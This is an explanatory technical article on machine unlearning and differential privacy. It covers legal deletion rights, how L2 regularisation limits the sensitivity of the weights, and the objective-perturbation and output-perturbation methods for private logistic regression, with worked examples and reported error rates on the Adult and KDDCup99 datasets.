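# Objective Perturbation and Regularisation as Limits on a Model's Sensitivity to Individual Training Points

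## Why single training examples matter when data must be deleted

Training fits a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on, to a collection of examples. The parameters still carry the influence of those examples after training, so deleting a record from the training database does not change the model. Machine unlearning is the field that studies how to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data (the retain set) does this perfectly, but takes as much computation as a full training run. Faster methods correct the existing parameters, and they work best when no single example had much influence on them. A developer can limit that influence in advance by penalising large parameters or by adding random noise to the quantity that training minimises. Both measures tend to make the model less accurate.

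### Where deletion requests come from

The best-known source of deletion rights is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. A request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The organisation can refuse under five exceptions, which include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate, counts erasure among the rights that people exercise most often. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations. They rated overall compliance as average and found that many organisations struggle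 to delete data even from ordinary back-ups. California's privacy statutes also grant deletion rights, as noted in *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning research by Zhang, Xia and colleagues.

A developer may also need to delete data for reasons unrelated to privacy. An attacker may have planted examples that corrupt the model (data poisoning), or the developer may find copyrighted material it had no licence to use. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) lists both reasons alongside Article 17.

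European authorities have moved towards accepting, with qualifications, that the right to erasure extends to trained models. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, states in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people have rights over the training data, and also over the model unless it is anonymous, which large language models generally are not. The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy and allows developers to retrain periodically, so that one run covers several requests. A developer normally has one month to answer a request and can extend that by two months.

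A developer can refuse to retrain a model where the cost would be disproportionate. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a model for insurers gives out details of a customer's claim settlement, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Where retraining is not feasible, the developer can filter the model's outputs instead, but the data remains in the model. The CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

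Legal scholars do not all accept the cost argument. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who hold that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method has a proven guarantee. Their argument would weaken if another method gained one. The EDPB observes in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. In a passage on sensitive categories such as health and political opinion, it adds that algorithms able to guarantee deletion may become an alternative to retraining or output filters, but it does not define such a guarantee.

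Retraining a model after every deletion request can take a long time, even when the model is small. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) needed 15.6 seconds to train a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, and 0.04 seconds to delete an example by updating the model instead of retraining it. At those speeds, handling 10,000 requests one at a time would take about 43 hours by retraining and under seven minutes by updating. For a small neural network that reads house numbers, a single retraining run took more than an hour and a half.

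### The training objective

Logistic regression, the model in the digit experiment, is simple enough to allow exact statements about deletion. Each training example i has a list of features x_i, which the developer scales to length at most 1, and a label y_i of +1 or −1. The model has a vector w with one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score w·x, whose sign is the predicted class. The loss on one example is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if the label is +1 and 2.13 if the label is −1.

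Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the weights with the smallest average loss on the training data. In practice developers add a penalty on large weights, which gives the training objective

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·x_i, y_i) + (λ/2)||w||²

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss and ||w||² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is the L2 penalty, and λ is the regularisation strength. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, use this averaged form. Guo and colleagues work with the sum of the losses, which multiplies the whole objective by n and leaves the best weights unchanged.

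The penalty matters for deletion because of the shape it gives the objective. The logistic loss is convex, meaning that its graph is a bowl without separate valleys, but parts of the bowl can be almost flat, and on a flat floor a tiny change in the data can move the lowest point a long way. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, the unpenalised objective has no lowest point at all, since doubling the weights always lowers the loss further. The L2 penalty removes the flat parts. It makes the objective λ-strongly convex, which means that for any two weight vectors w and v, and any α between 0 and 1,

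J(αw + (1−α)v) ≤ αJ(w) + (1−α)J(v) − (λ/2)α(1−α)||w − v||²

Between any two points, the graph of the objective lies below the straight line joining them, by an amount that grows with λ and with the squared distance between the points. So exactly one w is best, and moving away from it in any direction raises the objective by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance moved.

### Sensitivity

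A regression with a single weight is the easiest place to see how far the best weights move when one example is removed. It predicts a number y as wx, with the squared loss ½(wx − y)² and the same L2 penalty (ridge regression). The best weight is Σxy / (Σx² + nλ). Suppose nine ordinary examples all have x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, so a weight of 1 fits them exactly, and a tenth example is an outlier with x = 1 and y = −2.

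| λ | Weight with the outlier | Weight after retraining without it | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At λ = 0.01, one outlier among ten examples moves the weight from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so deleting it means undoing a shift of 0.89. At λ = 1, the shift is about a fifth as large, but the model's predictions are less accurate. As the third column shows, even after the outlier is deleted, this model predicts 0.10 for an ordinary example whose true value is 0.5, because the stronger penalty holds the weight near zero whatever the data look like.

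Sensitivity is the largest shift in the trained weights that changing or removing one training example can cause. It is usually defined globally, as the maximum over every possible dataset and example, so it is much larger than the shifts in a typical dataset. The squared loss has no finite sensitivity unless the developer caps the target values y, because the gradient keeps growing as an outlier becomes more extreme. With the logistic loss, no example's gradient can exceed 1 in length when the features have length at most 1. Together with strong convexity, this limit keeps the sensitivity below a constant divided by nλ, where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the regularisation penalty. Doubling the dataset therefore lowers the bound as much as doubling the penalty.

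Real training examples differ widely in how much they affect the model. Guo and colleagues ranked the training digits by the size of the correction needed to delete each one. Oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest corrections, and typical ones needed the smallest. Unusual records are therefore the hardest to delete, and their owners may also have the most reason to request deletion.

### Why nearly the same parameters are not enough

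Guo and colleagues use a small regression to show why it isn't enough for a fast deletion method to get close to the weights that retraining would have produced. The dataset has d examples and d features. Example i has a 1 in feature i, zeros everywhere else, and the target value i, so each weight depends on a single example. With five examples, the loss ½(wx − y)² and λ = 0.1, the third weight is 3/1.5 = 2. Retraining without the third example sets that weight to exactly 0, because only the penalty acts on it.

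Suppose a fast deletion method leaves the third weight at 0.001. The result is extremely close to the retrained model, but anyone who inspects it can tell that the third example was once in the data, because a model that had never trained on it would have a weight of exactly zero there. The same would be true if the leftover weight were one millionth.

Noise would hide what remains of the deleted example. Suppose the developer adds a random linear term (1/n) b·w to the objective, with each entry of b drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ = 1. Retraining without the third example then gives a third weight of −b₃/(4λ), a random number with a standard deviation of 2.5, so nobody can detect a leftover of 0.001. The noise also moves each of the four weights that should remain by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Since their correct values lie between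 1 and 5, that is a serious loss of accuracy in such a small dataset.

### Differential privacy and certified removal

Researchers make "nobody can tell" precise by comparing probability distributions over trained models. The comparison comes from differential privacy, a framework for publishing results computed from personal data. Let A be a randomised training algorithm, D a dataset, x an example in D, M a method that deletes an example from a trained model, and T any set of possible models.

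| | (ε, δ)-differential privacy | (ε, δ)-certified removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it compares | Training on D and training on D′, for any two datasets that differ in one example | Deleting x from the model trained on D, and training on D without x |
| Condition | P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ | P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ, and the same with the two probabilities exchanged |

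A smaller ε sets a stricter limit. With ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 1.11, and with ε = 1 by up to about 2.72. The term δ allows a small probability that this limit fails; Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001 in their experiments. Exact retraining meets the certified removal condition with ε = δ = 0. Heinzler and colleagues use a variant in which the retrained model also goes through the deletion procedure, with an empty request, so that both models receive the same kind of noise.

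A differentially private model satisfies the certified removal condition for one example without any update, since its distribution would have been nearly the same without that example. But a model can allow easy deletion without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps its training examples and labels a new case by the most similar one, is not private, yet deleting an example from it is trivial. Heinzler and colleagues explain that differential privacy has to hide every example, while certified removal has to hide only what the developer removed and can leave the retained data exposed. Guo and colleagues place retraining at one end of a spectrum and differential privacy at the other, and observe that most differentially private models lose a good deal of accuracy even at large ε.

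The weaker condition only compares the updated model with a retrained one, so it does not limit what an observer can learn if they also have the model from before the deletion. Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that use the difference between the two versions to reconstruct the deleted data. Exact retraining is also vulnerable to these attacks. A differentially private model that needs no update avoids the problem, because the developer never releases a second version.

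### The two settings and what they trade

With noise included, the training objective is

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·x_i, y_i) + (λ/2)||w||² + (1/n) b·w

and the developer chooses λ and σ, the standard deviation of each entry of b. Raising λ makes every example's influence smaller, so a fast update (typically a Newton update, a single correction computed from the curvature of the objective) leaves a smaller error behind. Raising σ hides a larger error. The developer can spend either gain on a stricter guarantee, meaning a smaller ε or δ, or on cheaper deletion, meaning more requests between one full retraining and the next. Accuracy usually pays for both.

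Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 8s in MNIST. At ε = 1, increasing the regularisation strength λ and the perturbation scale σ allowed many more deletions before retraining but lowered test accuracy. With the number of deletions fixed at 100, a larger ε allowed a smaller σ, and accuracy recovered. Very large values of λ also reduced accuracy, because the penalty then outweighs the loss.

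The settings also interact. The noise term shifts the best weights by at most ||b||/(nλ), so a stronger penalty reduces the effect of the noise as well as the influence of individual examples. A model that already needs a fairly large λ to generalise well can therefore tolerate more noise with little further loss of accuracy. But the developer has to choose both values early, because the vector b is part of the training objective. No one has asked for a deletion at that point, so the developer has to set the size of b by guessing how many people will.

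## Adding noise to the training objective: the 2011 method

Objective perturbation began as a way to publish a classifier without exposing the people in its training data. Kamalika Chaudhuri and Claire Monteleoni introduced it for logistic regression in 2008. Their later paper with Anand Sarwate, which circulated from 2009 and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2011, corrected an error in the first argument and extended the method to other losses. The three researchers aimed for ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the strictest form, and compared adding noise to the finished weights with adding it to the objective before training. Both methods rely on the L2 penalty to limit how far one example can move the weights.

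### How far one example can move the weights

Let D and D′ be two datasets of n examples that differ only in the last one, and let ℓ and ℓ′ be the losses on the last examples of D and D′ respectively. Let J be the training objective on D without noise, w₁ the weights that minimise it, and w₂ the weights that minimise the same objective on D′. The gradient of a function is the vector of its slopes along each coordinate, and it is zero at a minimum.

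1. On D this gives ∇J(w₁) = 0. The gradient on D′ is ∇J(w) + (1/n)(∇ℓ′(w) − ∇ℓ(w)), which is zero at w₂, so ∇J(w₂) = (1/n)(∇ℓ(w₂) − ∇ℓ′(w₂)).
2. Because J is λ-strongly convex, its gradient has to change by a minimum amount between any two points: (∇J(w₂) − ∇J(w₁))·(w₂ − w₁) ≥ λ||w₂ − w₁||². The penalty contributes exactly the right-hand side, and the convex losses contribute zero or more.
3. Since ∇J(w₁) = 0, the left-hand side is ∇J(w₂)·(w₂ − w₁), which is at most ||∇J(w₂)|| times ||w₂ − w₁||. Dividing by the distance gives ||w₂ − w₁|| ≤ ||∇J(w₂)||/λ.
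4. With features of length at most 1, the logistic loss on any example has a gradient of length at most 1. So ||∇J(w₂)|| ≤ 2/n, and

||w₂ − w₁|| ≤ 2/(nλ)

No bound smaller than 2/(nλ) holds for every loss that meets these conditions. With the linear loss w·x, the best weights are −(1/(nλ)) Σx_i, and replacing an example x of length 1 with −x moves them by exactly 2/(nλ). Razaviyayn's lecture slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning From an Optimization Lens*, give the general form 2L/(nλ) for losses whose gradients have length at most L. Logistic regression rarely gets near the limit. An example that the model classifies correctly with a score of 2 has a gradient of length at most 0.12, so replacing one such example with another moves the weights by at most about an eighth of the bound.

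The bound applies when the developer replaces an example. Adding or removing one changes only one gradient, and for that case Wang and Redberg (2021) derive a bound half as large in their lecture notes *Objective Perturbation*, provided the total penalty nλ stays fixed. They also confirm that the sensitivity is unbounded without the penalty.

### Why the penalty alone gives no privacy

Training without noise is deterministic. It gives w₁ with probability 1 on D and probability 0 on D′, unless the two solutions coincide, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. Someone who knows the other n − 1 examples can train on each candidate for the last one and see which result matches the published weights, even when a large λ brings the results close together.

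Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the penalty limits the size of the change in the weight vector but leaves its direction sensitive to the data. As λ grows, the logistic regression weights approach (1/(2nλ)) Σ y_i x_i. Doubling λ then halves their length without changing their direction, which alone determines the predicted class. A stronger penalty can therefore make the shift from one example arbitrarily small without changing that example's effect on the predictions.

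### Noise on the finished weights

Output perturbation applies a recipe that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2006: compute the result, then add noise in proportion to its sensitivity. The developer

- minimises J to get w₁;
- draws a random vector b with density proportional to exp(−β||b||), where β = nλε/2;
- releases w₁ + b.

The noise b has a uniformly random direction and an average length of d/β = 2d/(nλε), where d is the number of features. If the released vector is w, the noise must have been w − w₁ under D and w − w₂ under D′. The lengths of these two vectors differ by at most 2/(nλ), so their densities differ by a factor of at most exp(β · 2/(nλ)) = e^ε, which proves the privacy guarantee.

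Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a set of census records with n = 45,220 people and d = 105 features after cleaning. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. At ε = 0.1 and λ = 10^−2.5 (about 0.003), the sensitivity bound is 0.014 and the noise vector has an average length of about 15. In a typical draw, the noise shifts the score of a person whose feature vector has length 1 by about 1.4, which is large given that a score of 2 indicates fair confidence. At λ = 10^−7, the typical shift is about 45,000 and the released model is almost entirely noise.

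### Noise in the objective

Objective perturbation adds (1/n) b·w to the objective and then minimises. Razaviyayn describes the effect as tilting the loss landscape. The density of b is proportional to exp(−(ε′/2)||b||), so its average length is 2d/ε′. The sensitivity of the weights does not appear in this formula. Most of the privacy budget goes into ε′, but a part of it, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call slack, does not:

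ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ))

Here c is the largest second derivative of the loss, which is 1/4 for the logistic loss. If the slack is at least ε, none of ε is left for the noise. The algorithm then sets ε′ = ε/2 and raises the penalty until the slack equals the other half of ε. The total regularisation strength becomes c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)), regardless of the λ the developer chose.

The proof runs the training backwards. Setting the gradient of the noisy objective on D to zero gives

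b = −Σ∇ℓ_i(w) − nλw

For a given dataset, each possible output w therefore corresponds to exactly one noise vector b. The density of w is the density of that b multiplied by the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of the map from w to b, which measures how much the map stretches volume. Comparing the densities of w under D and D′ means comparing two such products.

The noise vectors that produce w under D and D′ differ by ∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ′(w), since the other terms in the formula for b are the same. This difference has length at most 2, so the noise densities differ by a factor of at most e^(ε′).

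The stretching factor is the determinant of A = nλI + Σ∇²ℓ_i(w), the total curvature of the objective at w. Every eigenvalue of A is at least nλ. Changing one example removes curvature of at most c in one direction and adds at most c in another, and Chaudhuri and colleagues show that this changes the determinant by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nλ))². The slack is the logarithm of this bound, so multiplying e^(ε′) by the bound gives e^ε, which completes the proof.

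An example affects the output distribution in two ways. Its gradient shifts the weights, and its curvature changes how far the noise moves the minimiser. The noise masks the first effect but not the second. The penalty only keeps the second small relative to nλ, so the developer has to subtract an allowance for it from ε. The factor is larger than necessary, because the curvature that one example adds partly offsets the curvature that the other takes away. *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, 2012) extended the analysis and introduced the Gaussian version of b that deletion methods reuse. As *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) notes, the proof also assumes that the developer releases the exact minimiser of the noisy objective, whereas practical solvers stop slightly short of it.

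### Results on the Adult data

Chaudhuri and colleagues trained logistic regression on Adult at ε = 0.1 with eight values of λ. They averaged each error rate over 10-fold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, ten times) and, for the two private methods, over 50 draws of the noise. About a quarter of the people in the data earn more than $50,000, so a model that always predicts the lower bracket has an error of about 0.25. The sensitivity and slack columns below come from the formulas above with n = 45,220.

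| λ | Sensitivity bound | Slack | Error, no privacy | Error, output perturbation | Error, objective perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^−10 | 442,000 | 21.8 | 0.1540 | 0.5318 | 0.8248 |
| 10^−7 | 442 | 8.06 | **0.1533** | 0.5318 | 0.8248 |
| 10^−4 | 0.44 | 0.108 | 0.1654 | 0.5175 | 0.8248 |
| 10^−3.5 | 0.14 | 0.035 | 0.1694 | 0.4928 | 0.2694 |
| 10^−3 | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.1758 | 0.4310 | 0.2369 |
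| 10^−2.5 | 0.014 | 0.0035 | 0.1895 | 0.3163 | **0.2161** |
| 10^−2 | 0.0044 | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | **0.2395** | 0.2305 |
| 10^−1.5 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 | 0.2478 | 0.2456 | 0.2475 |

The three identical errors at the top of the last column come from the extra penalty. At λ = 10^−4 the slack is already 0.108, more than the whole ε of 0.1, so the algorithm raises the total regularisation strength to about 2.2 × 10^−4. It does the same for every smaller λ, and the three rows are in effect one experiment. (Cross-validation leaves about 40,700 examples for each training run, which makes the figure 2.4 × 10^−4.)

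The size of that error, 0.8248, is harder to explain. Always predicting the higher bracket would be wrong only 75% of the time, and noise in a random direction should do no worse than about 50% on average. The settings at λ = 10^−3.5 are only slightly gentler, yet the error there is 0.2694. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not comment on the higher error. The numerical solver may have failed to reach the minimum. In any case, the left end of that curve is weak evidence about the method itself.

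Both private methods have a U-shaped error curve. Their error is high at small λ because the noise outweighs the data, and at large λ because the penalty does. At λ = 10^−1.5, all three methods have errors close to 0.25, no better than the constant guess. The non-private model does best at 10^−7. It hardly needs a penalty because, with 45,000 examples and 105 weights, it has little risk of overfitting. The private methods also need the penalty to keep the noise from moving the weights too far, and the best λ for objective perturbation is about 30,000 times larger than for the non-private model.

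The table also gives a rough split of the accuracy loss between the penalty and the noise. At its best λ, objective perturbation has an error 6.3 percentage points above the best non-private error. A non-private model with the same λ is 3.6 points worse than the best, so more than half of the loss comes from the penalty and the remaining 2.7 points from the noise. For output perturbation at its best λ, the penalty accounts for 7.9 points and the noise for only 0.7, because the method needs such a strong penalty to control its noise. Objective perturbation keeps only about a third of the best non-private model's advantage over the constant guess, and output perturbation keeps about a tenth.

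### A second dataset and a second loss

Chaudhuri and colleagues repeated the experiment on 70,000 network connections from KDDCup99, where the task is to detect denial-of-service attacks, which make up about 20% of the records. They also trained support vector machines, which normally use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x). The proof for objective perturbation does not apply to the hinge loss because its derivative jumps at a corner, so they used the Huber loss, which rounds the corner off. At the setting they chose, the Huber loss has a second derivative of at most c = 1. The best errors at ε = 0.1, with the λ that gave them, were as follows.

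| Data and loss | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, logistic | 0.1533 (10^−7) | 0.2395 (10^−2) | 0.2161 (10^−2.5) |
| Adult, Huber | 0.1521 (10^−7) | 0.2376 (10^−2) | 0.2046 (10^−2.5) |
| KDDCup99, logistic | 0.0016 (10^−7) | 0.0304 (10^−2) | 0.0113 (10^−2.5) |
| KDDCup99, Huber | 0.0013 (10^−7) | 0.0092 (10^−2) | 0.0064 (10^−2) |

Objective perturbation has the lower error in all four comparisons. On KDDCup99 both private methods are useful classifiers, although their errors are several times the non-private errors.

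The Huber results on KDDCup99 also show a flaw in the rule for the extra penalty. Objective perturbation had an error of 0.0191 at every λ up to 10^−5, 0.1827 at 10^−3.5, and 0.0123 at 10^−3. At 10^−3.5, with 63,000 examples in each training run, the slack is 0.098. This is just under ε, so the algorithm adds no extra penalty, leaving ε′ at about 0.002. The noise vector is then about 24 times as long as it would be with the extra penalty. A developer who uses the method as published should keep λ well above the value at which the slack equals ε, which is roughly 2c/(nε) for small ε.

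### Why noise in the objective does less damage

If the data added no curvature to the objective, objective perturbation and output perturbation would perform about equally well. On Adult at λ = 10^−2.5, the noise vector in the objective has an average length of about 2,180. Dividing by nλ gives a shift in the weights of at most about 15, almost the same as the average length of the noise in output perturbation.

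The noise b shifts the weights by −(1/n)(H + λI)⁻¹b, where H is the average curvature of the losses between the old solution and the new one. In a direction where the data supply curvature h, the shift is proportional to 1/(h + λ). It reaches its limit, which is proportional to 1/λ, only in directions where the penalty is the sole source of curvature. With h = 0.03 and λ = 0.003, the shift is about a tenth of that limit. Output perturbation, by contrast, adds the same amount of noise in every direction.

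The data can do much to reduce the noise in only a few directions. With features of length at most 1, the curvatures of the logistic loss over all 105 directions add up to at most 1/4, an average of at most 0.0024, which is less than the penalty. The curvature is concentrated in directions where the training examples are large or vary a lot. The noise is therefore smallest in these directions, where an error in the weights changes the most scores.

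Chaudhuri and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern. With probability 1 − p, the noise raises the (noise-free) training objective above its minimum by at most

- 2d²(c + λ) ln²(d/p) / (λ²n²ε²) for output perturbation;
- 4d² ln²(d/p) / (λn²ε²) for objective perturbation, when the slack is small enough to ignore.

The bound for objective perturbation is smaller than the one for output perturbation by a factor of (c + λ)/(2λ), which is about 40 for logistic regression at λ = 10^−2.5. Both bounds are very loose. At p = 0.05, the smaller one is about 40 on Adult, while a model with all its weights at zero has an objective of only 0.69. The bounds are more useful for showing how the best λ scales. Balancing each bound against the penalty gives a best λ proportional to d/(nε) for objective perturbation and to (d/(nε))^(2/3) for output perturbation. Since d/(nε) is well below 1 here (0.023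 on Adult), output perturbation needs the larger λ, as it did in three of the four experiments.

Objective perturbation's advantage over output perturbation grows on harder problems. For the private classifier to come within g of the expected loss of a reference classifier w₀, the number of examples that privacy requires grows with d||w₀||²/g^1.5 under output perturbation. Under objective perturbation, the part that depends on d grows only with d||w₀||/g. Classes that lie close together need a long w₀, and doubling its length quadruples the first quantity but only doubles the second. Razaviyayn's slides give a similar result for Gaussian noise and a penalty tuned to the problem. The excess loss scales with √d/(nε) for objective perturbation and with the square root of that quantity for output perturbation, which is 0.1 when the quantity itself is 0.01.

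### What the guarantee requires

The 2011 proof for objective perturbation, like the one for output perturbation, assumes a strongly convex penalty and a convex loss with bounded gradients. It also assumes that the loss has a bounded second derivative, which limits how much one training point can change the Jacobian determinant in the proof.

Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, attribute the need for bounded gradients to the form of the noise. A random linear term shifts the minimum but leaves the curvature unchanged, so linear noise also requires a fixed penalty to keep the solution stable and a cap on gradients to limit what one person contributes. Cortild and Cartis keep the linear noise but also make the quadratic term random, which lets the curvature limit the sensitivity. Their method only needs the gradients of different examples to be close to each other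 at one publicly known point, which is a weaker condition than a cap on gradients everywhere.

The 2011 theory doesn't cover the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because it isn't strongly convex. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that changing one example can then move the solution a long way. *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (Sakata and Tanzawa, 2026) studies linear regression with this penalty (the LASSO, which sets many weights to exactly zero), using a measure of how distinguishable neighbouring datasets are on average. Sakata and Tanzawa found that stronger regularisation can improve privacy, as in the L2 case. They also found that objective perturbation can hide an example better than output perturbation, as long as replacing the example doesn't change which weights are zero. But too much noise in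 the objective can destabilise the solution and make it more sensitive to a single example. These are average-case results for randomly generated Gaussian data, so they don't provide a differential privacy guarantee. They suggest that the L2 penalty is part of the reason more noise reliably gives more privacy in the 2011 method.

### Choosing λ without leaking data

Everything so far assumes that λ is fixed before anyone looks at the data. In practice, developers train with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. The choice then depends on those examples, and someone who sees the final classifier may be able to infer λ and, through it, learn something about the data. This also affects deletion, because if a record helped to select λ, removing the record from the weights but keeping λ does not remove all of its influence.

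This leak is probably small in most cases. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) demonstrates it with a support vector machine trained without privacy on 40 synthetic points, and presents the example as a constructed corner case. But a proof of privacy has to cover corner cases, and the paper criticises the common practice of tuning without privacy and then training once more with privacy.

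Chaudhuri and colleagues offer two solutions. If a smaller public dataset from the same distribution exists, the developer can tune λ on that, at no cost in privacy. Otherwise they propose the following procedure for m candidate values:

1. Split the data into m + 1 equal parts.
2. Train one private classifier on each of the first m parts, each with a different λ.
3. Count the mistakes z_i that each classifier makes on the last part.
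4. Release classifier i with probability proportional to exp(−εz_i/2).

Each person's record is in only one part, so it affects either one classifier or the final selection, and the whole procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy with the same ε as a single training run. The random selection raises the error rate only slightly when the last part is large. With probability 1 − p, the chosen classifier makes at most 2 ln(m/p)/ε more mistakes than the best one. For m = 5 candidates, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.05, this bound is 184 mistakes, or 0.7 percentage points on the 25,000 validation examples in the KDDCup99 experiment.

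The larger drawback is that each classifier gets less training data. Trying the eight values in the Adult table would leave about 5,000 people for each classifier, and at a given λ the noise in output perturbation would be nine times as large as with the full dataset. Chaudhuri and colleagues judged Adult too small for private tuning and tested the procedure only on KDDCup99, with five candidate values of λ. Each private classifier trained on 60,000 to 120,000 examples, while the non-private models could use 300,000 to 600,000 because they reused the same data for every λ. Error usually fell as the private training sets grew, and objective perturbation did better than output perturbation throughout.

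Chaudhuri and colleagues selected the best λ for each method by looking at the error rates and did not count the privacy loss from this choice in ε, so the best errors at fixed ε on Adult and KDDCup99 are somewhat optimistic. The comparison between the two methods is probably fair, since both had the same advantage, but a developer with only the Adult data could not have reached an error of 0.2161 with a guarantee of ε = 0.1 that covered the tuning.

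Later methods avoid splitting the data. The simplest is to train every candidate on all of it and add up the privacy losses, so five runs at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 0.5. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes this method and tighter ways of counting. It recommends that developers report a guarantee for the final training run and, ideally, a second, weaker one that includes the tuning. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar showed in 2019 that the privacy loss from private selection can be much smaller than the sum. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) puts the resulting loss at roughly three times that of a single run. It also finds that this kind of bound is nearly exact for a constructed selection problem but overstates the loss when the underlying algorithm is noisy gradient descent. *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2024) adjusts the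 regularisation strength in small noisy steps, each based on two private training runs, instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates.

Tuning still uses enough of the privacy budget to influence the choice of training method. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, treat this as a disadvantage of noisy gradient descent, which also has a learning rate and a batch size to set. For one set of private baselines, *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reserves half of the privacy budget for choosing the learning rate and fixes every other setting in advance.

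## Objective perturbation since 2011: approximate solutions and tighter accounting

The 2011 proof recovers the noise vector b from the released weights, which is possible only at the exact minimum, but solvers stop slightly short of it. If a solver stops at w, where the gradient of n times the objective is r, the noise was b = r − Σ∇ℓ_i(w) − nλw, and r depends on the data and on the solver's path. The proof does not bound how much r can differ between two neighbouring datasets. Ordinary software therefore produces weights very close to the private ones, but without the privacy guarantee. Researchers have since closed this gap, and have also changed the noise, the accounting and the conditions on the loss.

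### Gaussian noise

Kifer and colleagues changed the noise in 2012, before anyone dealt with the solver. They draw each entry of b from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and accept a small δ in return. Suppose each example's loss is convex, with a gradient of length at most L and a second derivative of at most c. In the version that Redberg and colleagues give, the exact minimiser of the noisy objective is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

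nλ ≥ 2c/ε and σ ≥ (L/ε) √(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)

In their statement of the theorem, Cortild and Cartis also require that each example curve the objective in at most one direction. Logistic regression meets this condition because its loss depends on the weights only through the score w·x.

The first condition replaces the slack in the 2011 method by making the penalty strong enough that one example's curvature uses up only part of ε. Its threshold is about the same as the one below which the 2011 algorithm adds a penalty. The second condition improves on the 2011 method because the length of a Gaussian noise vector grows with √d, where d is the number of features, while the length of the 2011 noise grows with d.

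On Adult, which has 105 features, the change hardly matters. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 99 and a typical noise vector has length 1,010. The 2011 noise, adjusted to cover removing an example instead of replacing it, has an average length of about 1,070. With 10,000 features, the typical length would be about 9,900, and the 2011 noise would average about 100,000.

Kifer and colleagues also bound how far the noise and the added penalty raise the training loss above its minimum. On average, the increase is at most 2σ²d/(n²λ) + (λ/2)||w*||², where w* is the set of weights that minimises the loss without noise or penalty. Choosing λ to make the two terms equal gives a bound of 2σ√d ||w*||/n, which for Adult is 0.045 times the length of w*.

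Their theorem also allows a penalty with corners, such as the L1 penalty, in addition to the L2 term, which must stay in the objective. They handle the corners by smoothing them and taking a limit.

### Stopping short of the minimum

Roger Iyengar and colleagues published approximate minima perturbation in 2019, in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*. The developer

1. draws b from a Gaussian distribution and forms the noisy objective;
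2. runs any solver until the gradient of n times the objective has length at most τ, a tolerance fixed in advance;
3. adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_out to each weight and releases the result.

The L2 penalty keeps the second noise small. Because n times the objective is nλ-strongly convex, a point where its gradient has length at most τ lies within τ/(nλ) of the exact minimiser. Redberg and colleagues treat the output as two releases, the exact minimiser and the solver's error. Objective perturbation already protects the minimiser. The error vector can differ by at most 2τ/(nλ) between neighbouring datasets, so ordinary Gaussian noise protects it.

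Redberg and colleagues set τ = 0.01 and σ_out = 0.15 for every dataset they tried. With nλ = 12.5, the solver's error can then differ by at most 0.0016, about a hundredth of the noise added to hide it. This noise shifts the score of a person whose feature vector has length 1 by about 0.15, whereas output perturbation at ε = 0.1 shifted it by 1.4 on Adult. So approximate minima perturbation mainly changes the computation, with little extra loss of accuracy.

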